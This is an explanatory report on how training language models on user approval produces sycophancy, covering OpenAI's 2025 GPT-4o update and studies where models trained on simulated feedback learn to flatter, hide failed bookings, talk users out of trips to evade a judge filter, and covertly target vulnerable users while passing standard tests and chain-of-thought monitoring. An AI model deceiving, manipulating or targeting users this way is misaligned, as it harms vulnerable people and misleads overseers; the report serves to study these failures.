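The thumbs reward can't have been the only source of sycophancy, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Other companies' models also tend to side with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, they also sided with the writer on 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

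### Why the checks missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the automated tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet been added to the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but a sycophantic chatbot can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith.

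The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. These all depended on whether users liked the new version, which they did. The test therefore shared a weakness with the new reward. If someone describes a reckless plan, gets praise for it and presses thumbs-up, that press raises the reward in training and also improves the test result. Meta's A/B test of version 12 was a more independent check, because the main reward for that version came from annotators.

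Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They weren't looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model because the test users had liked it. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

User feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days of the full release, though OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of feedback. A written complaint can explain what is wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. People can also compare their experiences after a general release, whereas someone who gets an odd reply in a small test can't know that others got one too.

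### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

OpenAI's explanation depends on people sometimes rewarding agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 Americans. The final version, the 2026 paper, added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people rated the endorsing chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more willing to return to it for similar questions. They also trusted it more.

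These participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so they may have given high ratings because they thought the advice was sound rather than because they wanted flattery. A thumbs-down could also penalise a correct answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, one participant had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly. A chatbot designed to be less sycophantic corrected the theory, but the participant ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

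Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, so their result could reflect a dislike of disapproval as much as a liking for agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

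In two other experiments that compared a more sycophantic model with an ordinary one, people did not prefer the more sycophantic model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or had no chatbot. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

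In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. Among 200 people discussing policy questions, satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the baseline. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline.

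| Experiment | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | How people rated the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving chatbot | Better replies, more trust, more willingness to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Neutral and challenging chatbots | 54.6% preferred it |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Less useful and less enjoyable |
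| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Ordinary chatbot | No significant difference |

The results are consistent if people rate a chatbot lower when it criticises them but gain little from more agreement than ordinary models already offer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, rewarding approval would make a blunt model more agreeable, but the effect would weaken as the model approached that level.

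That doesn't fully explain the April update, which was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor and still pleased the people who tested it. One possible reason is that everyone in these experiments gave ratings, whereas thumbs data come only from people who press a button, who may like agreement more than others do. Another is that the researchers used written instructions to create the extra sycophancy, which may produce cruder flattery than training does. The update also changed other things that users may have liked. None of these experiments tested the April model or trained a model on its users' ratings.

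### Effects on judgement and relationships

Agreeable answers may also do harm. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. Nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right. The experiments with invented dilemmas avoid this problem because Reddit users had judged the person in each one to be in the wrong. The effects there were larger, but participants only had to imagine being that person. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made little difference to people's judgements, and neither did believing that a human had written it.

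These experiments had no group that went without advice, so they can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first leaning. Even so, talking to it moved the choices of people with opposite first leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. With a more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chatbot.

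This is good evidence that a moderately sycophantic chatbot can still give useful advice. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would push people further apart. However, the benefit disappeared when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Dividing an investment also probably involves less pride than a quarrel with a friend, so the result may not apply to such quarrels.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for slower effects in a three-week trial. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory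 measure. It is also unclear from this comparison whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

People kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful throughout the three weeks, and their sense that it understood them grew. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal, in its first post, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. In this trial, three weeks of satisfaction ratings would still have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. A longer period helps only if people come to regret that the chatbot agreed with them, or if the company also measures something other than satisfaction.

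### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try an optional early-testing phase and explain even small updates to users. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs data, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

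According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, the company also scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests with the main model, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

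These reductions are large, but the card doesn't give the starting rate. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%. A sycophancy score is also a proxy, and OpenAI both trained on such a score and reported its improvement. A model could lower its score by failing to agree with users who are right, so a fuller test would include conversations with such users.

OpenAI also continued to train on user signals. GPT-5 included a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each reply. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Because the router can't write replies, it has less room than a chatbot to exploit user approval, although it could learn to choose whichever model flatters more. In describing how OpenAI trained the models themselves, the GPT-5 system card doesn't mention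 thumbs-up or thumbs-down data.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects missing from the April launch process. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's 2026 system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, describes safety tests built from conversations representative of difficult real ones. Using data from users this way is safer than rewarding their approval, because their reactions don't determine which answers pass.

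Naveed and Fain independently tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated view on 72% of questions about language research, where a neutral model would average 50%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions, the model's final accuracy was 60% by default and 82% with the accuracy-first instructions. Naveed and Fain didn't run the same tests on GPT-4o, so their figures can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since April 2025.

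## Language models trained on simulated users, a few of them easily exploited

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a thumbs reward in isolation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. The models reliably learned feedback gaming, which means they exploited the way users already gave ratings. The paper uses this term instead of the older "feedback tampering", which suggests a deeper change, such as altering what a user values.

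### The training loop

The chatbot was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round it held 160 conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the ten best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the ten worst thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

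Training used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, without comparing replies. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the findings don't depend on KTO.

These ratings contain much less noise than thumbs from real users. The researchers averaged over the probabilities that the simulator gave to each number, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 became 7.4. They inferred the thumbs from these averages because the simulators were bad at following instructions to react only occasionally. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 conversation openings. No run used the same opening twice, which kept the chatbot from succeeding by memorising particular users.

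### Four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way.

| Setting | What raises the user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | No mention of errors | To hide that the booking tool had failed |
| Action-advice | Trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
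| Political-questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some bad advice in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour became common within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medicine from work to buy tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing and advises her on how to avoid getting caught.

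In the booking-assistance task, the booking tool always fails and the user can't see it fail. The trained chatbot sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes questioned whether the user should make the trip or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. It had been told in its standing instructions that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which came close to describing the loophole. The untrained model had the same instructions and rarely misused them, so training caused the change, but the hint may have made the loophole easier to find.

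Action-advice rewards the chatbot for changing what the user does. The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, and another model estimates how likely they are to go ahead after hearing the chatbot's advice. Users who go ahead report a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but they wanted to find out whether manipulation could emerge rather than estimate how often it would.

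### When only 2% of users reward harm

Many people with a gambling problem would prefer a chatbot that helped them stop, so for the central experiment Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported their harmful habit, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot also received notes on each user, like those a real chatbot might keep in memory. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

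The researchers reduced the share of gameable users in steps to 2%, and the chatbot still learned to give those users harmful advice. Carroll said in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, that the chatbot treated the other 98% appropriately or much as it had before training. In one check, a user asked a trained model about trying methamphetamine, and the model strongly advised against it. When the researchers added two lines saying that the user relied heavily on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

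An average reward permits this because a chatbot that can tell users apart can harm a few of them without lowering the ratings it gets from the rest. If gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a safe one 3, while other users rate a harmful reply 1 and a safe one 8, the average is highest when the chatbot gives harmful replies only to the gameable users.

| Policy | Rating from the gameable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
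|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with everybody | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Harmful with everybody | 9 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

A chatbot that had to treat all users alike would do far better by being safe. One that can recognise gameable users can exploit only them, gaining 6 points on each and losing nothing on the rest. If 2% of users are gameable, its average rises by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12. The gain shrinks with the gameable share but stays above zero as long as there are any such users.

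Training on the highest-rated conversations can also give rare users extra influence. In a mixed batch of 160 conversations, about three (2%) would be with gameable users. If those three users rated harmful replies 9 and nobody else gave more than 8, they would supply three of the ten thumbs-up examples.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that the share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how much harmful advice those users received. The researchers argue that the number of gameable examples matters more than the share, much as a language model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text. If so, a large service could have a problem even if very few of its users are gameable, because 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000 examples.

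### Recognising users without a label

A real chatbot's notes may not make it so obvious who is easily led. Williams and colleagues tried four other versions of the experiment, with half the users gameable:

- When the notes were missing but the user's message made the difference fairly clear, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than it had with notes.
- When the message gave little away, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
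- When both groups sent identical opening messages, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, it again learned faster than it had from notes about gullibility.

The colour version shows that the experiment can work even when the notes don't describe gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing gullibility made the model more careful, which slowed the learning of harmful behaviour.

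However, a model can gain reward by targeting gameable users much more easily when they are half the population than when they are 2%. With the ratings in the table, a harmful reply gains 6 points if the user is gameable and loses 7 otherwise, so it raises the expected reward only if the user has a more than 7/13, or 54%, chance of being gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a cue only slightly more common among them is enough to pass that threshold. If 2% are, the cue has to be about 57 times as common among gameable users as among others.

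In the version with identical openings, the effect of harmful behavior on the average rating depends on the share of gameable users. Compared with being safe with everybody, harming 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others would raise the average by 1.55 points if half the users were gameable. If only 2% were, it would lower the average by 1.28 points, and training would discourage it. Williams and colleagues also expected these rates of harm to depend on the gameable share. They tested rare gameable users with clear cues and common ones with vague cues, but not rare ones with vague cues, which may be the more realistic combination.

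### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to continue safety training by mixing in examples from two public datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless answers. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter the conversations chosen as positive examples, removing those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cutoff at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, especially in therapy-talk, but no version was best in every setting, and combining versions didn't always combine their benefits.

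In the booking-assistance task, the filter backfired. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would have discovered eventually, and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In Carroll's example, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot replies that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. The judge model had information showing that the tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still failed to filter out many such replies. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive to manipulate remains after each form of manipulation is removed.

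The filter failed for a different reason in therapy-talk and political-questions. It removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest in their LessWrong post that the chatbot extrapolated from differences among acceptable replies. Suppose the filter removes every reply with a harm score above 2, and users rate the remaining replies 5 if their harm score is 1.2 and 6 if it is 1.8. Training on these ratings rewards slightly more encouragement, and the chatbot may continue in that direction past 2. Preventing this would require also checking which harmless replies users prefer, which is much harder than only removing the harmful ones.

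### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that include the user's own guess, to see whether the guess changes its answer. In the other, it gives feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, with hints such as "I wrote the argument". In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences. Training often barely changed the scores, even when every user had been gameable. After training with 2% gameable users, the scores matched the original model's.

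The test prompts contained no notes about dependent users, so they lacked the cue that triggered the 2% model's harmful behaviour. The result resembles a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue that an attacker normally plants. But the missing cue can't be the whole explanation, because the tests also often missed harmful behaviour in the models trained only on gameable users, which needed no cue. Those tests were probably too unlike the training conversations. Tests on more closely related tasks did reveal problems, such as the model trained on action-advice also lying about bookings.

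Adding safety data improved the therapy-talk model's scores on the standard sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to reduce its harmful advice. This made the tests more misleading, because a company relying on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

In a reply on the LessWrong post, the researchers said a company could probably afford to test periodically with each user's stored memory included. They expected this to catch some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour. The company would also need to check results for individual users or groups, because even if every gameable user in the 2% experiment received harmful advice, the overall rate of harmful advice would be only about 2%.

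Another possible check is to have the model write out its reasoning before it replies. Williams and colleagues tried this with a model trained on 10% gameable users, although its training had included no written reasoning. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but only one of 20 replies advised against it. The model occasionally wrote that it was exploiting the user's dependence, but a monitor looking for such admissions would miss most of the harmful replies. These passages are also weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may differ from the process that produces the answer and the researchers pressed the model hard to explain its motives.

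### How much simulated users can show

In the overspending conversations, the instructions for a gameable user said that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so the setup rewarded harmful advice by design. The experiments test whether a model learns to find and exploit users like this during training, but they can't show how many real users behave this way.

Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough. They give several reasons to expect such a minority: people like to have their views confirmed, they rate advice before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Repeatedly training and deploying such models with real people would have been very expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead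 human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism with real people, though the stakes were lower and the models did not target vulnerable individuals.

Real users may also prefer agreement less strongly than simulated ones do. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people rated the endorsing chatbot's replies only modestly higher than the disapproving one's. Targeting still earns more reward when the difference is smaller, but the difference takes more data to detect, particularly when few people press a button.

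Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest engagement training could have contributed to one chatbot's behaviour. But this doesn't show that the training caused the behaviour, because there are so few cases and no comparison with similar platforms.

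Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, with less tuning of the training settings, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of Llama 3. All of these models are now old and small by commercial standards, however, and the other common objection is that results from an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence about today's much larger ones.

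### Larger models can be safer or more exploitative

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined the effect of model size more closely. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions, in which half the users were gameable. None of the models is newer than Llama 3, so the study adds more evidence about size than about current models.

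They also replaced KTO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt and favours the better-rated ones. Williams and colleagues' method picks the best conversations from a large batch, so one unusual harmful reply can enter training if it gets a high rating. Under GRPO, a harmful reply must be among the few the model generates for that prompt, so earlier safety training has more chance to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour.

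Eshuijs and colleagues measured targeting by comparing the harm in replies to gameable users with the harm in replies to others. Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) but more in action-advice and political-questions (0.81 and 0.72). The 11 models came from several families, so size wasn't the only difference among them, but the reversal between settings is large enough to take seriously.

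To explain this, the researchers made action-advice more like therapy-talk one step at a time. Telling the chatbot to act as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger models and more targeting. The correlation came close to the one in therapy-talk only after they also added notes about vulnerability and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings but are better at detecting and exploiting a tone that seeks validation. A warning in a user's notes may therefore protect that user, but a larger model may pose a greater risk to someone whose vulnerability shows only in their writing.

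Safety training explains much of the protection against targeting gameable users in therapy-talk. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it targeted these users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no targeting before they were trained on simulated users, but afterward the 4-billion-parameter model targeted users more than two smaller versions did.

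A sycophancy test before training was more informative in action-advice, where models that started out less sycophantic later targeted gameable users much less (−0.87). The relationship was weaker in political-questions and absent in therapy-talk, and most other safety tests predicted little. A company could use such a test to help choose a starting model, but it would still need to check the trained chatbot in the setting where people will use it.

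The simulated users also rewarded some harmless behaviour. Replies that asked the user a question earned higher ratings in both advice settings, so chatbots could gain approval without encouraging harm. Meta's heart reward, by contrast, came from real users and had led to fewer follow-up questions. The two rewards differ in several ways, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that models learn the same behaviour from simulated users as from real ones.

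### Other experiments and remedies

In other simulations, biased users also made models less honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that an assistant trained on its conversations with simulated users and their feedback became significantly less honest when 10% of the users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that training on conversations preferred by biased users consistently reduced honesty. It reports that dishonest behaviour was less severe when the training data was cleaner, which is more encouraging than the booking results, but even a little contaminated data carried some risk.

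Newer remedies change the reward as well as the data. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions methods that use rewards aimed specifically at deception, or signals from the model's self-monitoring. A penalty for false statements should discourage false claims about bookings. But it might not stop a chatbot from talking someone out of a film festival, because every sentence in that reply could be true. To prevent that, the penalty would also have to cover failing to mention the error.

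Companies could also limit what a model knows about the person rating it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who judge its replies, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't target one person's weaknesses. Removing memory notes from user-feedback training would bring it closer to that situation. But users would still reveal information in the conversation, and in one of the experiments two messages were enough for the model to target them. Removing the notes also wouldn't help with weaknesses that all users share, such as being unable to see that a booking has failed.
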